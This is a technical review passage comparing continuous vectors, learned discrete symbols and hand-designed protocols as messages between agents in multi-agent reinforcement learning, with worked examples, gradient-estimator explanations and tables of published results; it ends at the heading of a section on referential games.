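# Learned discrete languages against continuous and hand-designed messages in multi-agent reinforcement learning

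## The three kinds of message and how they are compared

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents, usually neural networks, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Each agent often sees only part of that environment, so researchers let the agents send one another messages. A message can be a vector of real numbers passed between networks, a symbol whose meaning arises during training, or a signal whose meaning or form a designer fixes in advance. Experiments comparing these three kinds do not all favor the same one, partly because they measure different outcomes and control for different factors.

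The standard small example, from *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (Lowe, Wu and colleagues, 2017), places a speaker and a listener in a flat world with three landmarks of different colours. The speaker observes the colour of the goal landmark and can only send messages. The listener can move and can observe where the landmarks are, but not which one is the goal. Both receive the same reward, which grows as the listener gets closer to the goal.

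### The decision problem

Neither agent's observation settles where the listener should go, a condition that researchers call partial observability. When all agents share one reward, the usual formal model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, defines it by a set of agents, a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, the probabilities with which joint actions lead from one state to the next, one reward function for the whole team, a set of observations for each agent with the probabilities of receiving them, and a horizon or discount factor. The agents never see the state itself. Agent $i$ picks its action from its own history,

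$$h_i = (a_{i,0}, o_{i,0}, \ldots, a_{i,t-1}, o_{i,t-1}),$$

where $a$ stands for its past actions and $o$ for its past observations.

This restriction makes the problem much harder. With two actions, two observations and three steps, an agent can face 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 observation histories, so it has 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies, and a pair of agents has 128² = 16,384. A fourth step raises the pair's count to about a billion. Solving a finite-horizon Dec-POMDP optimally is NEXP-complete, which Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential, whereas the fully observable version can be solved in polynomial time. If messages were free and unlimited, the agents could share everything they had seen, and the team could act as a single agent with all the observations.

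*Learning Translations* (2024) describes the Dec-POMDP-Com, a variant of the Dec-POMDP in which each agent has a set of communicative actions alongside its ordinary ones. Only the ordinary actions change the environment, and sending a message does not reduce the reward. Symbols therefore start without any meaning, and a designer who wants to limit bandwidth has to do so separately.

### Continuous, learned discrete and hand-designed messages

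A continuous message is a vector of real numbers (in practice, floating-point numbers) that one network computes and another takes as input. In the speaker-listener task, the vector for red might be (0.91, −0.20, 0.04). The networks learn these values in training, and there is no separate list of what they mean.

A discrete message consists of one or more symbols from a finite alphabet. Communication is called emergent if the symbols acquire their meaning during training, because using them in some way earns the agents reward. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) describes a typical set-up in which the agents have a small vocabulary, perhaps one token per time step, and no supervision of what the tokens mean. The speaker may learn to use symbol 2 for red in one training run, and symbol 3 in another run with a different random start.

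One kind of hand-designed message is the hand-written protocol, in which a person or a program fixes what every message means, such as 1 for red, 2 for green and 3 for blue. The listener then has an ordinary single-agent learning problem, since its input identifies the goal from the first episode. *Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Extremely Noisy Observations* (2018) includes a baseline like this, in which the communication pattern is hard-coded and the agents learn only their action policies.

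In a structured protocol, the designer fixes the format or the subject of the messages, and training supplies the content. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) lists an agent's observations, intentions and value estimates as possible subjects, and *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) tests plans. *HiComm* (Zhao, Jha and colleagues, 2026) fixes the format instead. The receiving agent picks a group of objects to ask about and a teammate to ask, and the teammate picks one object in that group and sends back its own raw feature vector for that object. The kinds of message can overlap, as in HiComm, where the addresses are discrete choices and the payload is a vector of real numbers.

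Wittner (2026) reviews 29 publications in *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* and calls static predefined messages insufficient for the large, changing state spaces of reinforcement learning. This can't be true of every task, because with three landmarks the three-word code is already optimal and a learned code can at best equal it. The claim is more plausible for tasks where nobody knows what the agents should tell each other.

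### How a sender learns what to send

Continuous messages are the easiest to train. The speaker's network, with weights θ, computes a message $m$ from its observation. The listener's network takes $m$ together with its own observation and produces an action, and the training procedure computes a loss $L$ from the outcome. Backpropagation, the standard method for working out how each weight affects the loss, then runs through the listener, across the message and into the speaker:

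$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial m}\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial \theta}.$$

The term $\partial L/\partial m$ has one entry per number in the message, and each entry gives the direction in which that number should change. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, point out that training with this gradient turns the two agents into one large network with the message as a layer inside it. Training therefore requires access to both networks, although the agents can act separately afterwards.

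The chain rule gives the speaker no useful gradient when the message is a discrete symbol. Suppose the speaker's network gives the three symbols scores of 2.0, 1.1 and 0.3 and sends the one with the highest score. Raising the second score to 1.2 doesn't change which symbol is sent, so it has no effect on the listener or the loss. The message changes only when another score overtakes the highest, and then it jumps. The derivative $\partial m/\partial \theta$ is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jump, so the product above gives no information about how to change the speaker's parameters.

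Reinforcement learning on the symbols avoids the gradient across the channel altogether, by treating the message as one more action. The REINFORCE rule changes the weights in proportion to

$$R \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(m \mid o),$$

where $R$ is the reward and $\pi_\theta(m \mid o)$ is the probability of sending $m$ after observing $o$. Symbols that preceded high rewards become more likely. Foerster, Assael and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, used Q-learning, which estimates the future reward of each action, and gave their method the name RIAL. Its network has separate outputs for actions and messages, so that five actions and ten messages need 15 outputs where a joint choice would need 50.

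Learning from reward alone works poorly because the speaker gets no reward for the right symbol until the listener interprets it correctly. If the listener walks the wrong way, the update makes the speaker less likely to send the right symbol again. Lowe and colleagues found that the listener ended up at the target 13.6% of the time with REINFORCE and 24.8% with deep Q-learning. Walking to a random landmark would succeed about 33% of the time. Their method reached 84.0%. It trains each agent with a critic, a network that scores actions and can use everyone's observations and actions during training, and it uses Gumbel-softmax for the symbols.

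Gumbel-softmax is a smooth stand-in for choosing one symbol. Jang, Gu and Poole (2016), in *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax*, start from a known trick for drawing symbol $i$ with probability $\pi_i$: add independent random noise $g_i$ from the Gumbel distribution to each $\log \pi_i$ and take the largest sum. They then replace "take the largest" with a softmax:

$$y_i = \frac{\exp((\log \pi_i + g_i)/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp((\log \pi_j + g_j)/\tau)}.$$

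Suppose three symbols have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the noise values are 0.1, 0.9 and −0.3. Adding the noise to the log probabilities gives −0.59, −0.30 and −1.91, so a hard choice would send the second symbol. At temperature τ = 1 the formula gives the blend (0.38, 0.51, 0.10), and at τ = 0.1 it gives (0.05, 0.95, 0.00). Gradients pass through both blends. A low temperature keeps the message close to a real symbol but makes the gradients noisy, while a high one gives steadier gradients and blurrier messages. Jang and colleagues start with a high temperature and lower it during training. One drawback is that the listener learns from blends but has to cope with pure symbols once training ends.

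The straight-through estimator keeps the hard choice and alters only the gradient. To quantise a vector, the sender rounds each number to the nearest of a few permitted levels. The listener receives the rounded values, and during backpropagation the training procedure treats the derivative of the rounding as 1. *Estimating or Propagating Gradients Through Stochastic Neurons for Conditional Computation* (2013) attributes the idea to a 2012 lecture by Geoffrey Hinton and notes that the estimate is biased. The estimate has the right sign for a single layer, but this is not guaranteed through several layers. Jang and colleagues offer a hybrid that sends a hard symbol forward and uses the Gumbel-softmax gradient backward.

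Foerster and colleagues' second method, DIAL, produces bits in another way. During training, the speaker adds noise to a real number, squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1, and sends it. During execution, it sends 1 if the original number is positive and 0 otherwise. The noise obscures values near zero, so training pushes the speaker towards large positive or negative numbers, which lose little when converted to bits.

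Results for discrete messages depend partly on which of these devices was used in training. Vanneste, Vanneste and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning using Backpropagation*, compared five of them using the same network architectures and settings. In one task, five agents each received a number from 0 to 255, broadcast one message, and had to judge whether all the numbers matched. The plain straight-through estimator scored 4.97 out of 5 and came close to that after about 5,000 training iterations. The other four scored between 4.59 and 4.76 and needed more than 60,000 iterations to peak. The researchers then gave ten agents a simpler choice between two numbers and, half the time, flipped one bit of a message in transit. The straight-through estimator fell to 5.1 out of 10, about what guessing would score, while the other four stayed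 above 9.8. The researchers' explanation is that the noise built into those four helps agents explore codes with some redundancy.

### How much a message can carry

Message capacity is the largest number of bits a message can carry, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinct messages. For the three common formats this gives:

| Format | Capacity in bits |
|---|---|
| One symbol out of $K$ | $\log_2 K$ |
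| A string of $L$ symbols | $L \log_2 K$ |
| $d$ single-precision numbers | $32d$ (nominal) |

Message capacity differs widely between two versions of the speaker-listener task. In *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025), the speaker chooses among three symbols, so a message carries at most log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits, exactly enough to identify one of three landmarks. In *Decentralized Multi-Agents by Imitation of a Centralized Controller* (2019), the speaker sends a vector of three numbers, nominally 96 bits at 32 bits each, or about sixty times what the task requires. Vanneste and colleagues' 256-number task needs a string of eight binary symbols, which carries 8 × log₂ 2 = 8 bits.

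Capacity also adds up over time. A speaker limited to two symbols can still distinguish three landmarks by speaking twice, so a fair comparison has to count bits per episode as well as bits per message.

The figure for vectors is nominal because a network rarely uses differences in the last decimal places. Longer vectors also don't always help. *MUTE* (Zuo, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents with unlimited messages and then removes the ones that contribute little. It tested several vector lengths in a task where cars must cross a junction without colliding, and the win rate was 0.85 with 4 numbers, 0.96 with 16 and 0.68 with 64.

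### Floor, full-information reference and headroom

A raw score doesn't show how much the messages contributed. For that one needs the no-message floor, which is the score of the same agents trained without any messages, and a full-information reference, which is the score of agents that receive all their teammates' observations or the whole state. The difference between them is the headroom, the room a message can fill. A method's score then becomes a share of that room:

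$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{floor}}{\text{full-information reference} - \text{floor}}.$$

The speaker-listener task can be worked out by hand if the reward is minus the squared distance from the listener's final position to the goal and the landmarks are fixed at (0, 0), (3, 0) and (0, 3). Without messages, the best the listener can do is stop at the average position, (1, 1), where the expected reward is −4. Lowe and colleagues saw this behaviour in failed runs, where the listener ignored the speaker and moved to the middle of the landmarks. A listener that sees the goal scores 0, so the headroom is 4. If the speaker can send one message with two possible symbols, an optimal code uses one symbol for (3, 0) and the other for the remaining pair, and the listener responds to the second symbol by stopping halfway between that pair. The expected reward is then −1.5, and the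 gap closed is 2.5/4, or 62.5%. With three symbols, the speaker can identify each landmark, which closes the rest of the gap.

Zhao and colleagues trained six attacking agents in a simulated computer network and compared HiComm with two learned protocols that send vectors, CACOM and T2MAC. They set the floor by filling the message slots with zeros, and the reference by giving each agent every teammate's view. They trained the agents with both IPPO, which gives each agent its own critic, and MAPPO, which uses a centralised critic. The percentages below are calculated from their reported rewards.

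| | Floor | Full information | Headroom | HiComm | CACOM | T2MAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | 1,436 | 1,763 | 327 | 28% | 25% | 57% |
| MAPPO | 990 | 2,110 | 1,120 | 85% | 63% | 50% |

T2MAC is well ahead under IPPO and last under MAPPO. Zhao and colleagues put more weight on the MAPPO row, arguing that IPPO leaves too little headroom to tell the methods apart. That is reasonable but a bit convenient, since T2MAC beats HiComm by 96 points under IPPO, about 29% of the headroom there. The results table doesn't report the spread across runs, so we can't tell whether that difference is noise. Oddly, MAPPO does much worse than IPPO when neither uses messages, so part of HiComm's gain under MAPPO comes from making up for a weakness of MAPPO. Measured from IPPO's no-message score of 1,436, HiComm's MAPPO score of 1,941 closes 75% of the gap instead of 85%.

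Other papers choose different end points. Zuo and colleagues use the same formula, but set 1 at the score of MASIA, a learned method that sends everything, and 0 at the score of QMIX, a separate algorithm without messages. The difference between these end points may therefore include more than the effect of messages. Several of the methods they tested score below 0, meaning that agents with messages did worse than QMIX without them. Vanneste and colleagues report that agents in a speaker-listener variant with several listeners can earn about −30 without communicating. Their best method averaged −19.5 and their worst −29.3, but they report no full-information score for this variant, so the share of the gap that their best method closes is unknown.

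A method can also beat the full-information reference, since the reference is itself a trained policy and may be poor. *RGMComm* (2023) explains that with $n$ agents the combined observations form a space of size $|O|^n$, so a network may learn a simple policy on a few symbols better than a complex one on all the observations. In *Learning to cooperate* (2020), a sender and a receiver often learned a navigation task faster than a single agent that saw the goal. The paper suggests that the single agent suffered more from the lack of tuning.

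A benchmark without headroom can't rank kinds of message, and sometimes the headroom is close to zero. *Centralized Training with Hybrid Execution in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports a task in which agents with everyone's observations did about as well as agents with only their own, because each agent could already see all the others and all the landmarks. *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (2026) tests agents built on a large language model. With full observability, the communicating agent was comparable to a non-communicating baseline in most conditions, but with partial observability it was clearly faster.

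Lazaridou and Baroni warn that a drop in score after removing the channel proves little, because the channel's extra network capacity may have helped learning even if the agents communicated nothing. For their no-communication baseline, Zhao and colleagues set the message slots to zero, which at least keeps the policy's input the same size.

### What "outperform" can mean

Papers use "outperform" in at least five different senses, and a method can succeed in one sense but not in another. Most commonly, it means that the agents earn higher reward, regardless of how much they communicate. Agents with full information usually score highest on this measure.

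Reward per bit is a separate matter. In the MAPPO runs above, full information gained 1,120 points over the floor using 8,421 kilobytes per receiver per episode, and HiComm gained 951 points using 7.7 kilobytes. *Decentralization of Multiagent Policies by Learning What to Communicate* (2019) varied messages from zero to seven 8-bit values in a game where a team defends against intruders. For defenders with an all-round view, one value (8 bits) brought performance close to that of an expert that sees the full state, and further values added little. A plain ratio of reward to bits is a poor summary because it favors methods that send almost nothing. At the strictest setting that Zuo and colleagues tried, messaging on one StarCraft map fell to 0.00 of its full rate, which makes the return per bit infinite even though the win rate fell from 0.74 to 0.39. Comparing methods at the same budget,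 or plotting reward against bits, avoids this problem.

Speed of learning is measured by the training needed to reach a given score. A hand-written protocol has an advantage because the sender has nothing to learn. Two learned methods with the same final score can also need very different amounts of training, as the iteration counts in the 256-number task show.

Work with strangers means cooperating with partners an agent did not train with. For three landmarks and three symbols there are 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 perfect codes, all of which earn the same reward. If training picks one at random, two speaker-listener pairs from separate runs agree on the whole code one time in six. With ten landmarks and ten symbols, the chance is about one in 3.6 million. By contrast, anyone with the specification can join a hand-written protocol. Wittner describes a middle way that uses an extra supervised signal to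 pull learned messages towards natural language, so that new agents or people can join without further training.

Readability is whether a person can tell what the messages mean. It overlaps with the ability to work with strangers, but a whole population of agents could share a code that no human understands. Discrete messages are easier to read because an observer can count how often each symbol appears in each situation. *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses them for interaction between humans and agents. In the speaker-listener task, a table of nine counts gives the entire dictionary. The advantage of discrete messages shrinks beyond toy tasks. Lazaridou and Baroni note that it is often unclear where one "word" ends and the next begins, and that agents may use the same symbol differently from one context or turn to the next.

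## Lever pulling, pursuit and walking robots: one network, two kinds of message

A fair comparison of message types changes only the message. Neither of the first two experiments with deep networks, both from 2016, did this, mainly because the researchers were trying to show that agents could learn to communicate at all.

### Two starting points from 2016

Foerster and colleagues tested RIAL and DIAL on a riddle about prisoners. Each day a warden picks one prisoner at random and takes him to a room with a light bulb. The prisoner can switch the bulb on or off, and can also announce that every prisoner has now visited the room. The team earns 1 if he is right and −1 if he is wrong, and time runs out after 6 days with three prisoners or 10 days with four. The bulb acts as a one-bit message to the next visitor.

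With three prisoners, both methods reached the best possible score within 5,000 episodes, well above agents without messages. DIAL with one network shared by all agents was the fastest. With four prisoners, DIAL with a shared network again did best, while RIAL with separate networks did no better than agents without messages. The two methods differed more in a second task, where two agents each saw a handwritten digit and had to name the other's digit after exchanging four one-bit messages. Four bits are enough to identify one of ten digits, since log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32. DIAL learned a binary code for the digits, but RIAL failed to learn the task.

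Foerster and colleagues explain the failure with a smaller game. Two agents each see a random bit, the first sends a one-bit message, and the second picks an action that is right or wrong depending on both random bits. Until the second agent learns to use the messages, it is right half the time whichever message the first one sends. Every message then has the same average reward, zero, and RIAL has nothing to reinforce. DIAL's gradient depends on what the second agent saw and did in each episode, so its updates don't cancel out.

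Under both methods, agents send single bits once training ends, so the experiment compares two training signals for the same kind of message. It has no arm in which agents still send real numbers at execution.

*Learning Multiagent Communication with Backpropagation* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and Fergus, 2016) compares continuous and discrete messages. In its model, CommNet, each agent receives the average of the other agents' internal activation vectors before computing its next layer. In the discrete baseline, each agent sends one symbol per communication step. The other agents can tell which symbols were sent, but not who sent them or how many times.

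In one task, a traffic junction, cars saw only the 3×3 cells around them and chose between moving and braking, and an episode failed if any two cars collided. In another, five agents fought five scripted opponents. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over five runs, in percent.

| Task | Network | No messages | Symbols | CommNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction, failures | Feed-forward | 20.6 ± 14.1 | 15.8 ± 9.3 | 2.2 ± 0.6 |
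| | Recurrent | 19.5 ± 4.5 | 15.2 ± 2.1 | 7.6 ± 1.4 |
| | LSTM (recurrent, with gated memory) | 9.4 ± 5.6 | 8.4 ± 3.4 | 1.6 ± 1.0 |
| Easy junction, failures | Feed-forward | 15.8 ± 12.5 | 1.1 ± 2.4 | 0.3 ± 0.1 |
| Hard junction, failures | Recurrent | 26.9 ± 6.0 | 28.2 ± 5.7 | 22.5 ± 6.1 |
| Combat, wins | Feed-forward | 34.2 ± 1.3 | 29.1 ± 6.7 | 44.5 ± 13.4 |
| | Recurrent | 37.3 ± 4.6 | 33.4 ± 9.4 | 44.4 ± 11.9 |
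| | LSTM | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 46.4 ± 0.7 | 49.5 ± 12.6 |

CommNet has the best average in every row, though in combat its results vary so much between runs that the lead is uncertain. In three rows, agents with symbols did worse than agents without messages. Agents can always ignore a message, so this is a failure of training, not a limit of symbols. The comparison also doesn't isolate message type, because Sukhbaatar and colleagues trained the symbols by reinforcement learning and the vectors by backpropagation, and the rule for combining symbols discards information that averaging keeps.

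### The lever game by hand

The same paper introduced a game simple enough to solve by hand. In each round, five agents are drawn from a pool, and each simultaneously pulls one of five levers. The reward is the number of different levers pulled, divided by five. Each agent sees only its own identity number.

If everyone pulls at random, a given lever stays untouched with probability (4/5)⁵ ≈ 0.328, so the expected reward is

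$$1 - \left(\tfrac{4}{5}\right)^5 \approx 0.672.$$

This is slightly below the true no-message floor, because agents can use their numbers without talking. Suppose the pool has 20 participants and four of them always pull lever 1, another four always pull lever 2, and so on. A lever then stays untouched only if all five drawn agents come from the other 16, and the expected reward is

$$1 - \binom{16}{5}\Big/\binom{20}{5} \approx 0.718.$$

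No policy without messages does better. With 100 participants the same rule earns 0.681, and with 500 it earns 0.674.

A hand-written protocol always earns the full reward of 1. Each agent announces its number and pulls the lever that matches its rank among the five, so all five pull different levers. If the game draws 3, 7, 8, 15 and 19, agent 8 hears two lower numbers and pulls lever 3. Announcing one number out of 20 takes log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits, and one out of 100 takes 6.64 bits.

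The rule still works if participants share symbols in pairs, so that agents 6 and 7 send the same one. If agent 7 receives its own symbol from someone else, the sender can only be agent 6, and the two can still order themselves correctly. Ten symbols, or 3.32 bits, are therefore enough for a perfect score with 20 participants.

Sukhbaatar and colleagues used a pool of 500 agents. CommNet scored 0.94 with reinforcement learning and 0.99 when trained directly on the correct levers. The same network without messages scored 0.59, which is worse than random play. Agents choosing at random among only four of the five levers would score 0.61, so the trained agents probably chose some levers more often than others. CommNet with reinforcement learning closes 85% of the gap between 0.59 and a perfect score, or 82% if the gap is measured from 0.674, the score agents can reach without messages. The difference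 is small here, but it shows that a trained baseline can underestimate what agents can do without messages.

### The same network with vectors, symbols and bit strings

Li, Zhou and colleagues came much closer to a clean comparison in *Learning Emergent Discrete Message Communication for Cooperative Reinforcement Learning* by keeping one network and changing the format of its messages. An encoder turns each agent's observation into a short list of scores. In the continuous version, the agent broadcasts the scores. In the one-hot version, it broadcasts only the position of the highest score, one symbol out of $b$. In the bit-string version, it compares pairs of scores and sends one bit per pair, so $b$ bits give $2^b$ possible messages. Each receiver takes a weighted sum of the incoming messages, with weights from an attention mechanism, which learns how much each sender matters to each receiver.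 All results are averages over five random seeds.

Besides the message format, the versions differ in two ways that have opposite effects on the comparison. The first puts the discrete messages at a disadvantage. Picking the highest score blocks the gradient, and to get around this, Li and colleagues feed each agent's scores directly into its own action network instead of using a straight-through estimator or Gumbel-softmax. This gives the encoder some gradient, but it trains the scores to help the sender choose its own action, not to help the listeners. With continuous messages, the listeners' gradients also reach the sender.

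The second difference helps the discrete messages. The network computes real-valued attention weights from other agents' observations and passes them to each agent's action network. Agents in the "discrete" versions therefore receive a few real numbers about their teammates as well as the one-hot or bit-string message, and the nominal message size excludes them.

### Levers with 20 and 100 participants

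In the lever game, continuous messages did best, and the length of the vector made little difference. Agents without messages scored close to random play. Discrete messages fell in between and generally improved with capacity, especially bit strings. Strings of 32 bits, which allow about four billion messages, did best among the discrete formats. One-hot messages were not far behind, but got worse beyond 128 symbols. The pattern was the same with 20 and 100 participants.

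Ten symbols are enough for perfect play with 20 participants, so capacity can't explain why discrete messages fell short there. The training signal is probably part of the reason. If nothing pushes participants towards different symbols, the code may be close to a random assignment. With 32 symbols assigned at random, at least two of the five drawn agents share a symbol in 28% of rounds. This falls to 8% with 128 symbols and to practically zero with 32-bit strings. A random code therefore needs far more capacity than a designed one, which fits the gains that Li and colleagues saw from larger vocabularies.

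The weighted sum also makes short bit strings harder to use. If the weights are equal and every participant sends its number in binary, participants 0 and 7 send 00000 and 00111, and participants 3 and 4 send 00011 and 00100. Both pairs add up to the same total, so participant 2 can't tell from the sum which pair is present. It needs to know, because it ranks above 0 but below both 3 and 4. One-hot messages avoid this problem because their sum counts how often each symbol occurs. A 32-bit string is long enough to do the same, with one position for each of 20 participants. Unequal attention weights can also help to tell the senders apart.

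Real-valued vectors avoid both problems almost automatically, because two participants hardly ever produce identical vectors and sums of unrelated vectors rarely coincide. In this game, the advantage of continuous messages seems to come from being easy to train and combine, since the information the agents need to exchange is itself discrete, a whole number below 20.

### Pursuit on a 7×7 grid

In the predator-prey task, four predators chase four prey. A capture earns 10 points but needs at least two predators next to the prey. The team loses 0.5 points when a predator tries alone and another 0.1 at each step. An episode lasts 50 steps. Predators see two cells in each direction. Li and colleagues changed this view so that predators could see nearby prey but not each other.

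Two baselines ran the task without messages, one with teammates hidden and one with teammates visible. Every method with messages scored between the two. Continuous messages did best, followed by bit strings, which caught up at 32 bits. When the number of possible messages was the same, one-hot symbols did slightly better than bit strings. All the discrete formats did far better than the baseline with teammates hidden.

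The run with visible teammates gives only a rough idea of the room for improvement. Those predators still see only two cells, so messages could in principle carry more information than the extra sight provides.

Li and colleagues then replaced the attention weights with equal weights, which hurt discrete messages much more than continuous ones. They suggest that continuous messages can make up for the missing weights by changing their own values, whereas discrete messages have too little room to do so. Another possible reason is that equal weights also remove the real numbers that discrete agents were receiving in addition to their messages. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, but if the second is right, some of the discrete messages' success depended on a continuous channel.

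To check whether the messages affected behaviour, the researchers trained separate classifiers to predict each agent's actions, one from the messages it had received and one from those it had sent. Continuous messages did best on the first test, closely followed by bit strings. On the second, bit strings overtook continuous messages at 32 bits, and one-hot messages were well behind. Agents using one-hot messages earned good returns even though the messages were relatively poor predictors of what the sender was about to do.

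With only 16 possible messages, a person could also take part. The researchers plotted past observations so that similar ones lay close together and labelled each with the message that the trained agents had sent. A person used this map to choose one predator's messages for 20 episodes. The team did slightly worse than when the agent chose its own messages and better than when they were random. This is some evidence that people can read the messages, though the person was looking them up on a map and may not have understood them.

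### Walking robots

In the third task, Multi-Walker, three two-legged robots carry a package. They earn reward for moving it forward and lose a lot of reward if a robot or the package falls. Observations and actions are continuous here, so the task is a useful check on the other two. Li and colleagues removed each robot's distance sensors and its view of its neighbours, so the robots could get information about each other only through messages.

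One-hot messages did about as well as continuous vectors. The best one-hot size was 32 symbols, or 5 bits per message, while the best vector had 16 numbers, nominally 512 bits. Vectors of four numbers did poorly. Bit strings had matched vectors in the pursuit task, but here they did worse than both other formats, and their results became worse and less consistent as the strings got longer. Agents using one-hot messages with 256 symbols scored lower than agents that sent no messages.

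Li and colleagues don't say why long bit strings failed here. Perhaps a walking robot's constantly moving joints keep changing the scores behind each message. A bit flips whenever its two scores change order, so more bits mean more abrupt changes in the listeners' input. One-hot messages change less often, because they depend only on which score is highest.

Most of the methods with messages also beat robots that had their original sensors and no messages. Each robot sees only its immediate neighbours, while messages let it hear from the whole team. The run with sensors was therefore too weak to serve as a full-information reference, and the gap between it and the run without sensors understates how much messages could improve performance.

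| Task | Continuous vectors | One-hot symbols | Bit strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levers | Best | Behind, worse beyond 128 symbols | Behind, best at 32 bits |
| Pursuit | Best | Slightly better than bit strings of equal capacity | Match vectors at 32 bits |
| Walkers | Best at 16 numbers, poor at 4 | About as good, best at 32 symbols | Worse, and decline with length |

### The choice of discretisation method

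The discrete results of Li and colleagues depend on how they trained the symbols. Vanneste, De Schepper and colleagues (2022), in *An Analysis of Discretization Methods for Communication Learning with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, compared five training methods with the same network and settings. They tested the straight-through estimator, as well as DIAL's noisy unit and Gumbel-softmax, each in its original form and in a hybrid with the straight-through trick. No method was best everywhere.

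The straight-through estimator, which performed best on the 256-number task, was the worst method on the speaker-listener task. Vanneste and colleagues repeated that task in 2023 with a second learning algorithm, which uses a centralised critic instead of Q-learning. The figures are average returns over five runs, and values closer to zero are better.

| Method | Q-learning | Centralised critic |
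|---|---|---|
| DIAL's noisy unit | −22.3 ± 4.5 | −13.1 ± 4.1 |
| Noisy unit, hybrid | −30.0 ± 9.4 | −13.3 ± 3.6 |
| Gumbel-softmax | −21.5 ± 4.8 | −14.1 ± 3.4 |
| Gumbel-softmax, hybrid | −24.2 ± 5.2 | −15.2 ± 4.5 |
| Straight-through estimator | −32.2 ± 6.8 | −23.5 ± 7.4 |

In the version with several listeners, the noisy unit did barely better than sending no messages, while its hybrid did best. Both Gumbel methods keep drawing random noise after training, so the speaker occasionally sends the wrong symbol.

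Based on these results, the 2023 paper recommends the noisy unit's hybrid as the only method that never fails. That seems a bit generous, because with Q-learning the hybrid came second to last in the speaker-listener task and was much less consistent than the plain version. It is still a reasonable default with a centralised critic.

All five methods in this comparison send bits, so it doesn't test whether discrete messages beat continuous ones. But it shows that the training method can matter as much as the message type. In the speaker-listener task, returns differ by more than 10 points between the best and worst ways of learning the same kind of message. An experiment that tries only one way of training symbols, as those of Sukhbaatar and colleagues and Li and colleagues did, gives at best a lower bound on what symbols can achieve.

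### Changing only the message

One way to make the training signal equal is to remove the gradient between agents for both kinds of message. Villanger and Bojesen (2023), in *Inductive Bias for Emergent Communication in a Continuous Setting*, did this in a game where one agent knows a three-letter sequence and the other has to guess it. The alphabet has three letters, which gives 27 possible sequences. After each guess, the first agent sends a message. The score falls with the number of turns, and the highest possible average is 1 with messages and about 0.11 without them.

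When both kinds of message were trained with plain reinforcement learning, continuous messages scored 0.778 ± 0.029 and discrete ones 0.693 ± 0.020 over 30 runs each. An extra training term that rewards sending different messages in different situations raised these scores to 0.897 and 0.782. These two scores are less comparable because the term has a different form for each kind of message. Letting gradients pass between the agents, which is possible only for the continuous messages in this experiment, raised the best score to 0.958. Continuous messages led even without these gradients, although the game's content is entirely discrete. Villanger and Bojesen attribute this lead to a smoother learning problem.

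Among recent studies, the one that comes closest to changing only the message type is from outside reinforcement learning. In *Emergent Compositional Communication for Latent World Properties* (Kaszyński, 2026), four senders each watch part of a video of two colliding balls. A receiver compares two such videos and decides which has the higher mass ratio and which has the more elastic collision. Each sender normally sends two symbols from an alphabet of five, trained with Gumbel-softmax. Kaszyński replaced each symbol with five real numbers between −1 and 1 and left the other settings unchanged. Both versions give the receiver 40 numbers, but the eight symbols carry at most 8 × log₂ 5 ≈ 18.6 bits, compared with a nominal 1,280 bits for the vectors.

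The two versions had comparable accuracy on unseen combinations. The continuous version collapsed during training in 5 of 20 runs, and the discrete version in none. If the two were equally stable, a split at least this uneven would arise by chance about 5% of the time, so this is moderate evidence that the discrete version is more stable. The training method may also suit symbols better, since it was designed for them. For instance, it regularly replaces the receivers with untrained ones, which forces the senders to use messages that a new receiver can learn quickly.

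Two other studies from 2026 find that discrete messages do better, but the methods they compare differ in more than the type of message. Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Bandwidth-Efficient Multi-Agent Communication through Information Bottleneck and Vector Quantization*, trained four agents in a search-and-rescue task on a 20×20 grid. Each message is the index of one of 16 learned vectors, so it takes 4 bits, and a learned gate controls when it is sent. The agents succeeded in 38.8% of episodes, against 31.5% with attention-based continuous messages, 35.2% when agents shared all their observations and 13.8% without messages. The method therefore closes 117% of the gap between no messages and full sharing. With a random gate, the same 16-symbol messages reached only 22.1%, so much of the lead comes from choosing when to send them. Methods that also learn how precise each message should be, such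 as the one in *Learning what to say and how precisely* (2025), make the two kinds of message even harder to tell apart.

In the other study, *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (Farooq and Iqbal, 2026), five drones try to capture three targets. Drones that sent messages using 128 symbols succeeded 73.8% of the time, against 71.8% for TarMAC and 70.2% for CommNet, which both send vectors. This is roughly a tie, because the standard deviation of the discrete result is 1.7 points and the three networks differ in more than their messages.

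The benefit of symbols was clearer when Farooq and Iqbal tried to check the drones' safety. They trained decision trees to copy each policy, so that a program could calculate quantities such as the probability of a collision. The trees chose the same action as the original network 97.9% of the time with symbols, 86.3% with TarMAC and 84.7% with CommNet. The program took 52 minutes for the discrete policy and about three hours for each of the others. It accepts only a finite set of messages, so they had to sort the continuous vectors into 128 groups first. Trees trained on the raw vectors reached only 85.1%, so the sorting doesn't explain the lower accuracy.

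## Referential games: naming an object to a partner

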